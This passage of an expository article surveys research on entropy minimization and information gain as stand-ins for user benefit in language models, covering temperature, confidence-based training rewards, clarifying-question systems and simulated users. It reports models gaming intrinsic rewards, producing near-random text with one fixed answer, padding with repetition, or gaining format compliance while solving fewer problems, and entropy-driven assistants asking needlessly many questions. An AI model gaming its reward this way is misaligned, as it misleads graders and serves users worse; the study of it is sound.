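|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 | 38% | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% | 1.23 | 42% | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 86.6%, 11.2%, 2.2% | 0.66 | 47% | 2.15 |
| Near 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 50% | Infinite |

Lowering the temperature helps because the assistant names its best guess more often. But the salmon still ranks first and the curry last at every temperature, so the chance of being right can't rise above 50%. The forecast gets steadily worse as the temperature falls, because people's tastes haven't changed.

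If the user instead says that they are vegetarian, the assistant rules out the salmon and assigns 60% to the risotto and 40% to the curry, an entropy of 0.97 bits. A temperature of about 0.35 gives the same entropy but raises the probability of salmon to 77%, so the assistant would probably offer fish to a vegetarian.

Random sampling reduces accuracy more in long responses. Suppose a solution has 20 critical steps, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 97%. Sampling from these probabilities gets all 20 steps right 54% of the time, while always choosing the most likely token gets them right every time. A less random model can therefore solve noticeably more problems without having any more information.

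*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that lowers the temperature at each token until the entropy is roughly half what it was, unless it was already low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 43.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with this method, and 40.8% when it always took the most likely token, which removes all randomness. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 23.1% and 19.6%. The lowest possible entropy therefore did not give the best results, even in mathematics, where each problem has one right answer.

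### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

Agarwal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make models more certain. In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-reward responses more probable. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct, but Agarwal and colleagues rewarded low token entropy instead, so the reward contained no information about the right answers. They did use a separate validation set to decide when to stop training.

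The table compares average accuracy before training, after training with the entropy reward, and after training with a reward for correct answers:

| Task and model | Before | Entropy reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.9% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 19.9% | 25.6% |
| Individual values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.9% | 66.0% | Not tested |

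The first row is the best evidence that low entropy can improve responses by itself. Other work found similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises semantic entropy, which doesn't penalise a model for wording the same answer in different ways. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps. A model can learn very little mathematics from one problem without its answer, so it must already have had most of the ability.

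The other two rows show how much this depends on the model and the task. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence poorly predicted correctness because the model started out weaker at mathematical reasoning.

In the individual values task, the closest of the three to personalisation, the model reads statements about a person and predicts whether that person would identify with a new statement. Entropy training made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues think the model's confidence reflected broad assumptions from its original training, which may not fit the individual. Training the model to be more confident in those assumptions adds no information about the person's values.

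### Why training can help at first

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) attribute both the gains and the failures to sharpening, in which training amplifies the preferences a model already has. Their main example is a reward for agreeing with the majority. The model answers a question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

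Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training optimised this reward fully, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more probable. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on that question rises from 40% toward 100%. If the right answer is a minority one that starts at 30%, accuracy falls toward zero.

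He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident without any change in whether its top answer was right. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

However, sharpening can also affect a model's answers to problems it wasn't trained on. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which the most highly rewarded response was usually wrong, it began to answer two other problems correctly. Training on a wrong answer can apparently reinforce behavior that helps with other problems.

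One such habit is putting the answer where the grader expects it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. They then separated correct answers from correctly formatted ones on about 500 test problems:

| Training steps | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
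|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would record 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, although the model had actually solved two fewer problems. After 40 steps it had solved 30 fewer. (The paper's text puts the final total at 235, but according to its own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also found its largest gains in models that began with scores near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. But it reports strong gains for models that already follow instructions well, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the accuracy of one such model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fall from 63.6% to 49.6% on the same test problems over 80 steps.

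Better formatting benefits the user if it means they get an answer at all. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it reached the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of entropy training, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it wrote down the right terms, added them incorrectly and submitted −5x + 3 without checking.

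Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence. As self-certainty training went on, one model used words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a check or a change of approach, more than a third less often. Less hesitation can save the user time but also leave mistakes uncaught.

### Why the gains disappear

The number of training steps before performance falls varies widely. Most of the base models that Zhang and colleagues trained began to decline after about 20 steps, though a model with extensive mathematical training was still improving after 80. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority-vote reward on 17,398 competition-style problems. Accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Even when He and colleagues tuned the training to be as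 stable as they could, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The collapsed models in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree, as they would if an assistant answered "risotto" to every request. The choice of target matters a lot here, because the tokens had very high entropy while the final answers had almost none.

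Rewards based on token probabilities lead to other shortcuts. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response favours short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, while a hundred have about 0.003%. Averaging the entropy over the response removes that bias, but He and colleagues found that models then filled their responses with repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

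*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in programming. After 30 steps of training with an entropy reward, a model solved 16.6% of benchmark problems, slightly more than the 15.4% it solved after 100 steps with a reward for passing real tests instead. The entropy-trained model did not keep its lead, and a model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. In the first 100 steps, all the certainty rewards shortened the average response from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

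Jin and colleagues also compared the model's confidence in right and wrong programs. Certainty training raised its confidence in both, which made right programs harder to tell from wrong ones. A system that uses entropy to decide when to ask the user a question would ask less often, including when a question was needed.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme divergence, in which two models' accuracy on validation problems fell to zero as their self-certainty rose.

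Lu and colleagues also found a better way to use self-certainty than rewarding a high average. Their method ranks the tokens in each response from most to least certain and compares several parts of this ranking with the same parts of other responses to the same question. It rewards only responses that beat at least three quarters of the others in these comparisons. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% on 12 benchmarks, up from 24.0%. The best version trained on average self-certainty reached 34.5%, and a version trained with correct answers reached 36.1%. A model's certainty can therefore be useful evidence about which of its responses is better, even if raising it as far as possible is harmful.

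Shafayat and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by stopping early, by using majority answers from the original model throughout, or by training on the easiest third of the problems. To find the stopping point, they needed correct answers for only about 1% of the data. A designer could not find that point from the model's rising certainty alone.

Entropy can also fall when training doesn't reward lower entropy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the process for five rounds. The entropy of the generated answers fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% before training to 56.7% after the last round. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

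Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more certain. If the answers are exact samples from the model's probabilities p(y), the average direction in which training pushes the model is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the rate of change as the model's parameters vary. The pushes cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. Sumit and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to two common practices that upset this balance: training twice on each answer and excluding improbable tokens when sampling. When they stopped doing both, in a single run, entropy stayed flat.

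They could also undo most of the overconfidence without using any correct answers. After each round, they raised the temperature until the model's average entropy matched that of the original model after calibration. This worked almost as well as using correct answers to choose the temperature. In this case, raising the model's entropy made its confidence more trustworthy.

### Requests with many good responses

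The questions so far have had a right answer or a test that a program must pass. But many requests, such as for a story or a birthday present idea, have a large number of good responses. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes the view that factual answers should have low diversity, while storytelling needs creativity and surprise.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reported that people's ratings of model-written text rose as the text became more probable, up to a point, and then fell. Very improbable text is often incoherent, while the most probable text can be bland or repetitive. A designer who kept lowering the temperature of a storytelling system would therefore improve it at first and later make it worse.

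The paper also treats diversity as a benefit in its own right. It measures a system's quality Q by the average human rating of its sentences and its diversity by their Shannon entropy H, and combines the two as

Q + λH,

where λ depends on how much diversity matters for the task. Suppose one system has an average rating of 4.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, while another has a rating of 4 and an entropy of 3 bits. The second is better whenever λ is above 0.25. In this formula, entropy raises the score, whereas a system that uses entropy reduction as a stand-in for utility counts the same variety against a response.

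Training a model on human text does not guarantee that its outputs will be suitably varied. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a proof that, in the worst case, even a model with a very small average error per token can produce long outputs whose entropy is far from that of human writing.

A user who tries another model for a different idea may also get the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that each model gives repetitive responses and that different models give strikingly similar ones. In its best-known example, most models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river or a weaver.

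The study also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example. People often preferred different responses. Automated graders matched human ratings less well on responses that were similar in overall quality but divided people. A designer therefore can't rely on such a grader to predict whether a particular user will like a response, and an average human rating may not help much either.

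In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of the evidence for similarity. They re-analysed the time metaphors with several methods, including labelling what each one compared time to, and did not find the two clusters that the original study described. They also object to the study's baseline, the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, because even two recipes for completely different dinners will look more alike than a recipe and a tax letter. They attribute much of the measured similarity to this effect, though some remains. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

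### Knowing the request and repeating the response

For open-ended requests, output entropy mixes uncertainty about what the user wants with variety among good responses. Write W for what the user wants, as the model sees it, and R for the response. The total entropy of the response is

H(R) = [H(R) − H(R | W)] + H(R | W).

The part in brackets is the information gain from learning what the user wants, and the last term is the variety that would remain.

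Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story, and the child is equally likely to want dragons or pirates. The model has eight equally good stories about each and picks one of the 16 at random, so its output has an entropy of 4 bits. Asking which subject the child prefers removes 1 bit. The other 3 bits come from the choice among eight stories, all of which the child would enjoy. A model that has collapsed onto a single dragon story has an entropy of zero, but its story is about the right subject only half the time and never varies.

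The context a system chooses depends on which entropy it minimises. Suppose it can either ask a child whether they want a story about dragons or pirates, or retrieve a sample dragon story that the model will copy word for word. The question lowers output entropy by 1 bit and the sample lowers it by 4, so a system that minimises output entropy will retrieve the sample. If it minimised only the entropy of what the child wants, it would ask the question, because the sample reveals nothing about the child.

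Low output entropy is suitable when there is one acceptable answer and the model's most likely answer is usually right, as with looking up a stadium's name or doing arithmetic the model is good at. It can also suit a request with many good responses if the user needs only one. Someone who wants a working program loses nothing if everyone else gets the same program. Low entropy is less suitable when the user wants variety, such as ten ideas for a party, or needs something different from what others get, such as a slogan that a rival café won't also have.

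A single request can call for low entropy in some parts of the response and higher entropy in others. If a vegetarian asks for a week of dinners, the assistant should consistently leave out meat and fish but vary the dishes.

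## Experiments with simulated users: asking questions to cut entropy or to raise reward

A request for a film or a recipe seldom comes with a standard for grading the response, but researchers can create one by simulating the user. They write down a hidden intent, such as a taste in films, and give it to a language model that plays the user. Another model acts as the assistant and sees only the request. It may ask questions before responding, and the simulated user answers them in line with the intent. A grader, usually a third language model, scores the response against that intent.

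Researchers can run the same simulated users against several assistants that differ only in how they choose questions. If one assistant chooses questions to reduce entropy and another to raise the expected score, comparing their final scores directly tests whether entropy reduction can stand in for user utility. The experiments also count the questions, so they can include the burden of answering them, which tests with known answers ignore.

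### Choosing questions by information gain

Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM to choose questions by information gain, without any further training of the language model. In the game of Twenty Questions, it repeats these steps:

1. The model lists about 15 hypotheses about the target that fit the answers so far, and the system gives each the same probability.
2. The model proposes 15 candidate questions.
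3. For each question, the system reads off how probable the model considers each answer under each hypothesis, and calculates the information gain.
4. It asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the history and drops any hypothesis that no longer fits.

Language models can list hypotheses that contradict earlier replies. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but its candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. BED-LLM therefore checks each hypothesis against every earlier reply and removes it if the model gives any of those replies a probability below 20%. The equal probabilities in step 1 counter the overconfidence described earlier.

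The calculation in step 3 subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the assistant knew the target, as with the earlier question about thrash metal. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of an assistant that wants to learn someone's taste in films and considers asking about their favourite ice cream. With four equally popular flavours, the answer has an entropy of 2 bits. But if horror fans and romance fans like the flavours in the same proportions, the answer would still have an entropy of 2 bits once the assistant knew the person's taste in films, so the information gain is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

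Now suppose the assistant asks whether a good film should leave the viewer cheerful or disturbed. If both answers are equally likely, the entropy is only 1 bit, so an assistant that looked for the least predictable answer would ask about ice cream instead. But if a person's taste in films predicts the answer 90% of the time, knowing that taste would leave only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the question gains 0.53 bits of information about that taste.

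Several earlier systems did look for the least predictable answer. This is equivalent to maximising information gain only if each hypothesis completely determines the reply. To test the shortcut, Choudhury and colleagues removed the subtraction from BED-LLM and kept everything else. They also tested BED-LLM without the check on hypotheses, and a model that they simply prompted to ask questions. The table shows how often each method had identified the target by the end of the game, averaged over six language models, with 100 targets in each set:

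| Targets | Simple prompt | Least predictable answer | Information gain | Information gain, unchecked hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 35.8% | 76.2% | 85.5% | 33.3% |
| Celebrities | 28.2% | 54.7% | 74.3% | 29.3% |
| Things | 27.0% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 17.8% |

Information gain beat the shortcut for every model and every set of targets. The subtraction adds almost no computation, since both parts of the formula use the same probabilities. But the last column shows how much the method depends on its starting beliefs. When the hypotheses could contradict earlier replies, choosing questions by information gain was no better overall than a simple prompt.

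Twenty Questions is close to an ideal case for entropy reduction. The player wins by identifying the target, all wrong guesses are equally bad, and the first 20 questions carry no penalty. Recommending films is a harder test, because many different films could please the same person.

Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real people and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model then played a user with that taste. The assistant asked five multiple-choice questions, and after each reply it recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. Choosing questions by information gain led to higher ratings than simple prompting, most clearly when the assistant and the user were different kinds of model. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve on simple prompting.

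This result supports the surrogate claim in a task with no single right answer to guess. However, the 200 people never rated the recommendations. The o3 model saw each person's complete rating history, so there were no held-back films for checking whether the simulated ratings matched the real person's.

### Selecting questions by how far answers agree

BED-LLM measures entropy over the user's tastes or the object the user has in mind. *CLAIM* instead uses the entropy of the answers that several language models give to a request. If that entropy is at least 0.45, the system treats the request as needing clarification. For example, if ten models answer and entropy is measured in nats, one answer that differs from the other nine gives an entropy of 0.33, which is below the threshold. Two matching answers that differ from the other eight give 0.50, which is above it.

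This decision also depends on a separate reasoning model, which judges whether the request is missing important information. If its judgment conflicts with the entropy signal, another model decides. The designers added these judges because models can disagree about a request that is clear enough to answer, or agree on an answer when they lack essential facts.

Once the system has decided that a request needs clarifying, it generates several questions and has a model simulate the user's reply to each. The language models then answer the request again with the reply included. If E₁ is the entropy of their answers before the reply and E₂ the entropy afterwards, the question's score is

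E₁ − E₂.

The highest-scoring question becomes training data for a single model that later makes these decisions by itself. *CLAIM* calls the score information gain, but computes it from one simulated reply instead of an average over the possible replies, so the score can be negative.

The score works badly in the cases that the extra judges catch. Suppose someone asks for gift ideas and every model suggests candles and chocolates, so E₁ is zero, but the reasoning model flags that the request doesn't mention the recipient. No question can then score above zero. If the reply is "It's for my father, who likes fishing," the models may suggest a variety of fishing gifts, which would raise the entropy and give the question a negative score. A question about the colour of the wrapping paper might leave the answers unchanged and score zero, so the system would rank it higher.

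### Putting a price on each question

Even a well-chosen question takes the user's time. The formula from Park and colleagues, n − k − B, subtracts as much for each question as for each wrong guess. They combine this penalty with a simple model of users in which everyone belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as travellers who like luxury and travellers on a budget. Each of a person's preferences differs from their group's with probability p.

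Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are the same size, and p is zero, so everyone follows their group exactly. An assistant that asks nothing gets five preferences wrong on average, for a utility of 5. Asking one question reveals the person's group and therefore the other nine preferences, which raises utility to 10 − 1 − 0 = 9.

At the other extreme, where p reaches 50%, the group gives no information about preferences, and each preference is an independent coin toss. One question still gains 1 bit, but it prevents only half a wrong guess on average, so utility falls from 5 to 10 − 1 − 4.5 = 4.5. In the previous case, a question with the same information gain and the same penalty raised utility by 4 points, because a bit adds more utility when it also settles other things the assistant has to get right.

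The policy with the highest average utility can be very bad for some users. If everyone shares their group's tastes and 95% of people belong to the larger group, an assistant that asks nothing and assumes the majority's tastes achieves an average utility of 9.5. But it gets all ten preferences wrong for people in the smaller group, leaving them with a utility of zero. Asking one question would lower the average to 9 but give everyone that same utility. Park and colleagues find that a designer who wants to limit such inequality has reason to make the assistant ask more questions than would maximize average utility.

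### Deciding whether to ask or act

In REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the assistant makes this comparison itself during a conversation. It asks a question only if the answer should improve the response enough to outweigh the downside of asking.

One of their test requests is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means the original and a 40% chance that they mean the remake. These probabilities are its belief b over the user's possible intents θ. When the user says something new, the ideal update multiplies each probability by how likely a user with that intent would be to say it:

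b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × P(reply | θ).

Suppose the user adds that the film was in colour, and someone who means the remake is nine times as likely to say this. The odds then move from 60:40 to 60:360, which gives the remake a probability of 86%. On questions like this, REVOIR approximates the update by having a language model propose five intents and rate how well each fits the conversation from 0 to 10. It then divides each rating by the sum of all five.

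Next, REVOIR estimates the value of answering at once. Write G(a, θ) for how good answer a would be for a user with intent θ, from 0 to 1. The expected reward is

V_act = Σ b(θ) G(a, θ) − (cost of reading the answer).

If naming the right actor earns 1 and naming the wrong one earns 0, the best single name is Gwenn, with a value of 0.6 before any penalty for reading it. To value a question, REVOIR simulates the reply that a user with each intent would give, updates its belief, calculates the value of answering at that point, and averages the results. It then subtracts a penalty for reading the question and writing the reply, which gives V_ask. If the reply to "Which version do you mean?" would reveal the user's intent, V_ask is 1 minus that penalty, so the assistant should ask if the penalty is below 0.4.

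Now suppose the assistant can also name both actors, and that this longer answer is worth 0.9 whichever film the user means. It should then ask only if the penalty for asking is below 0.1. Its belief hasn't changed, so the entropy is still 0.97 bits, but the assistant can now respond well without knowing which film the user means.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues obtain information gain as a special case by replacing G(a, θ) with log b(θ). The expected reward becomes

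Σ b(θ) log b(θ) = −H(θ).

If asking carries no penalty and acting brings no new information, V_ask − V_act is the expected fall in entropy. The proof for log loss gives the same result. In the example, the question's value by this measure is 0.97 bits, whether or not the assistant can name both actors.

In the question-answering experiments, the user incurs no penalty for messages up to a set number of words. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice that number. If the user's budget is 50 words, a 75-word reply incurs a penalty of 0.5 and a 20-word reply incurs none. The formula therefore penalizes long-winded exchanges but not the interruption itself, whereas Park and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to every question.

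### Entropy and reward on ambiguous questions

The most direct comparison uses CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible intents each. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one of those intents and graded the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two assistants that use entropy. One weighs information gain against the same costs as REVOIR, and the other keeps asking until entropy has fallen far enough below its maximum. All three propose intents, questions and answers in the same way, so they differ only in their rule for asking.

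With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, the entropy-based versions came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Most of the loss to the user was therefore the effort of answering the extra questions.

Detailed results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, show that the extra questions helped little. For the two methods that have a word budget, the table gives the smallest budget and the one at which each method was most accurate. The last two columns cover a version of the test in which the user may correct a wrong answer, and they count questions and corrections together.

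| Method | Questions | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, most accurate | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
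| REVOIR, most accurate | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

Without corrections, both methods asked roughly two questions at the smallest budget, and REVOIR was slightly more accurate. When the largest budget allowed the information-gain version nine questions, its correctness was still only 0.536. It kept asking because each reply made it more certain of the user's intent, whether or not its answer improved.

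These differences are small compared with the gap to the 0.619 scored by an assistant that paraphrased the reference answer. A plain prompt to reason before asking or answering did as well as the best information-gain version. Running that prompt 20 times and choosing among the results scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

At REVOIR's smallest budget, its two questions raised correctness by 0.042 over answering immediately, or about 0.022 each. A user who minds answering a question as much as losing 3% of the maximum score would be better off with the immediate answer.

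The rule that stops asking when entropy is low also needed a different threshold for each model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate questions, and the best value was 15% of maximum entropy for GPT-5.4-mini and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. A designer who changes the model would therefore have to collect scores and tune the rule again, which makes entropy somewhat less convenient.

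When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more than minimal time to reason, its immediate answers outscored every method that asked questions. It often listed several interpretations with an answer for each. In the Santa example, it named actors from the film, the remake and three television versions. Such an answer can serve the user well without reducing the assistant's uncertainty about what they meant. But the grader didn't penalise length, and someone who wanted one name might find the list tiresome.

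### When the user can correct the answer

A wrong answer can do some of the work of a question, because the user may reply with a correction. REVOIR includes this in the value of acting:

V_act = (reward now) + (chance of a correction) × (reward afterwards − cost of the correction).

In the Santa example, the assistant can name Gwenn at once and be right 60% of the time. Suppose a correction lowers the reward by 0.1, and so does asking and answering a question. Asking first then has an expected reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Acting first has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, which is higher because the user has to correct the assistant in only 40% of cases. If the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, acting first would have an expected reward of 0.6, and the assistant should ask.

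Information gain doesn't make this distinction, because the question reduces entropy by the same amount in both situations. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at its smallest budget when corrections were possible (1.00, down from 1.94). At all the larger budgets, even the total of questions and corrections fell. The information-gain version asked roughly as many questions as it did without corrections, and received corrections as well. The version with an entropy threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, close to the limit of ten.

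The information-gain version reached the highest correctness in this setting, 0.577 compared with 0.569 for REVOIR's best. But it needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6, so each additional one raised correctness by about 0.002. A user who cares only about the final answer might accept the extra ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate that REVOIR is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about 0.002 in correctness to avoid each clarification.

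The calculation treats a wrong answer as harmless once the user has corrected it. That is reasonable for a question about a film, but a correction may not undo a deleted file or a non-refundable flight booking. The user also has to notice the mistake. Someone who asks who played Santa and hears "Edmund Gwenn" may not realise that the answer is about a different version of the film.

REVOIR also predicts replies as if the user were attentive, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who answers one question in five with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR remained the most accurate method when its answer ended the conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, they also raised the share of such replies to as much as 90%. REVOIR and the information-gain version lost little accuracy, while the prompted assistants became noticeably less accurate. Keeping an explicit set of possible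 intents seems to help with unhelpful replies, whichever rule chooses the question.

### Preferences about breakfast

ADAPT tests a different skill. An assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Fixed rules check the finished breakfast and report what share of the relevant preferences it satisfies, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. The table shows results from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues for Llama-3.1-70B:

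| Assistant | Questions | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or act | 2.3 | 36.1% |
| Model trained to ask | 9.8 | 44.1% |
| Always asks | 22.2 | 52.1% |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 2.3 | 35.0% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 2.0 | 51.5% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences and example users | 2.1 | 58.8% |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

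With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied far more preferences than the trained model and asked about a fifth as many questions. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for people whose own profiles were among the examples. For people whose profiles were not, it satisfied 56.0%, compared with 42.9% for the trained model.

None of the assistants compared on ADAPT chose questions by entropy. The abstract lists information gain among the approaches that REVOIR beat across its two tasks, but the two were compared only on CondAmbigQA. The ADAPT results show that a value-based assistant can do well with few questions, but not how an entropy-based assistant with the same beliefs would have done.

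How REVOIR represents the user appears to matter more here than its rule for asking. One version weighs six complete profiles of what the person might like, while another keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. Both use the same rule to decide whether to ask. Without example users, REVOIR satisfied 35.0% of preferences with the complete profiles, no better than the prompted assistant, and 51.5% with the separate probabilities. An entropy-based assistant might gain just as much from a better description of the user.

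In ADAPT, Llama-3.1-70B acts as the user, and REVOIR uses the same model, with almost identical instructions, to forecast the user's replies. REVOIR isn't given the hidden preferences, but it can predict unusually accurately how someone with given preferences would express them. On CondAmbigQA, the simulated user was a different model from the assistant, which makes the test harder.

### How well simulated users predict real ones

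The survey experiments described earlier from *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* tested the same methods on real respondents and on simulated ones drawn from the system's own model, which allows a rare comparison between the two.

On simulated respondents, adaptive questions performed best at every budget short of asking every question. After 20 questions, log loss was 0.031 lower with adaptive questions than with either random questions or the fixed list. On real respondents, the advantage over random questions was only 0.011, and the fixed list beat both. A designer who tested only on simulated respondents would therefore have rejected the fixed list.

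The simulated people were still somewhat useful. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* compared the persona method with conventional adaptive tests, which used answers from more than 70,000 real respondents to estimate how people respond to each question. The persona method took its answer probabilities from a language model and used the real responses only to decide how common each persona was. After five questions, it had a lower log loss on real people than the best conventional test (1.019 versus 1.044).

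Results also depend on how predictable the simulated people are. On a sample of 10,000 real respondents, the researchers sharpened every persona's answer probabilities by squaring and rescaling them. With the fixed list, this slightly improved log loss after five questions, from 1.022 to 1.005. But it made log loss much worse after all 86 questions, 1.085 instead of 0.979, because each reply now counted as stronger evidence than it was. Errors in a simulated user may therefore show up only in longer conversations.

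For CondAmbigQA, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people at their university to read finished conversations, imagine having asked the question with the hidden intent, and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers' verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases (81%). But the readers were satisfied in 74 of the 89 cases, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often.

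The simulated user was much more reliable when it accepted an answer than when it rejected one. Readers agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In most of the disputed rejections, readers found the answer satisfactory even though it conflicted with the hidden intent. In the experiment with corrections, the simulated user corrects such an answer and gives the assistant another chance, whereas a real person might accept the wrong answer and leave.

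The readers also compared pairs of answers to the same question and rated 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched the grader's scores 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). Random errors partly cancel when researchers average over hundreds of conversations, but a consistent bias in the grader does not. REVOIR uses a scoring guide very similar to the grader's to decide whether to ask a question and which one to ask, so any quirk the two guides share could give it an advantage over the entropy-based versions, which don't use that guide when they decide what to ask.

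All the conversations in this check came from REVOIR or the prompted assistant, so no reader compared REVOIR's answers with an entropy-based assistant's. The readers also didn't say whether the assistant's questions were worth answering. The penalty for asking questions in these experiments is still a number the researchers chose.

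## Records of real users: search clicks, ratings and personal profiles

Search engines, film sites and online shops keep records of what their users clicked, rated and wrote. Researchers can use these records to test whether a piece of context would have helped a system predict what a real person did next, without using a language model to imitate that person. But the records usually don't show whether the person was glad of their choice, so researchers have to infer it.

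### Predicting the page a searcher wants

Krause and Horvitz define the utility of personal attributes as the reduction in entropy over the page a searcher will visit. They tested their approach on 247,684 searches by 9,523 people who had volunteered to share their search activity with Microsoft. The logs covered 14 months from December 2005. The researchers kept only queries made by at least 30 people, which left 914 distinct queries. They derived 31 attributes from the logs and from demographic details that users had supplied. Most were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person had ever visited a sports page.

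The logs don't record which page a searcher wanted, so Krause and Horvitz assumed it was on the first website where the person stayed for at least 30 seconds after the query. This rule filters out pages that people opened by mistake and left at once. But it also ignores a visit if someone finds tomorrow's weather in five seconds and leaves satisfied, and it counts a visit as a success if someone spends a minute on a confusing page before giving up.

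Krause and Horvitz measured how much entropy the attributes could remove by adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced entropy most. Occupation came first, followed by the type of internet domain the person was using and their age group. The total reduction levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 attributes.

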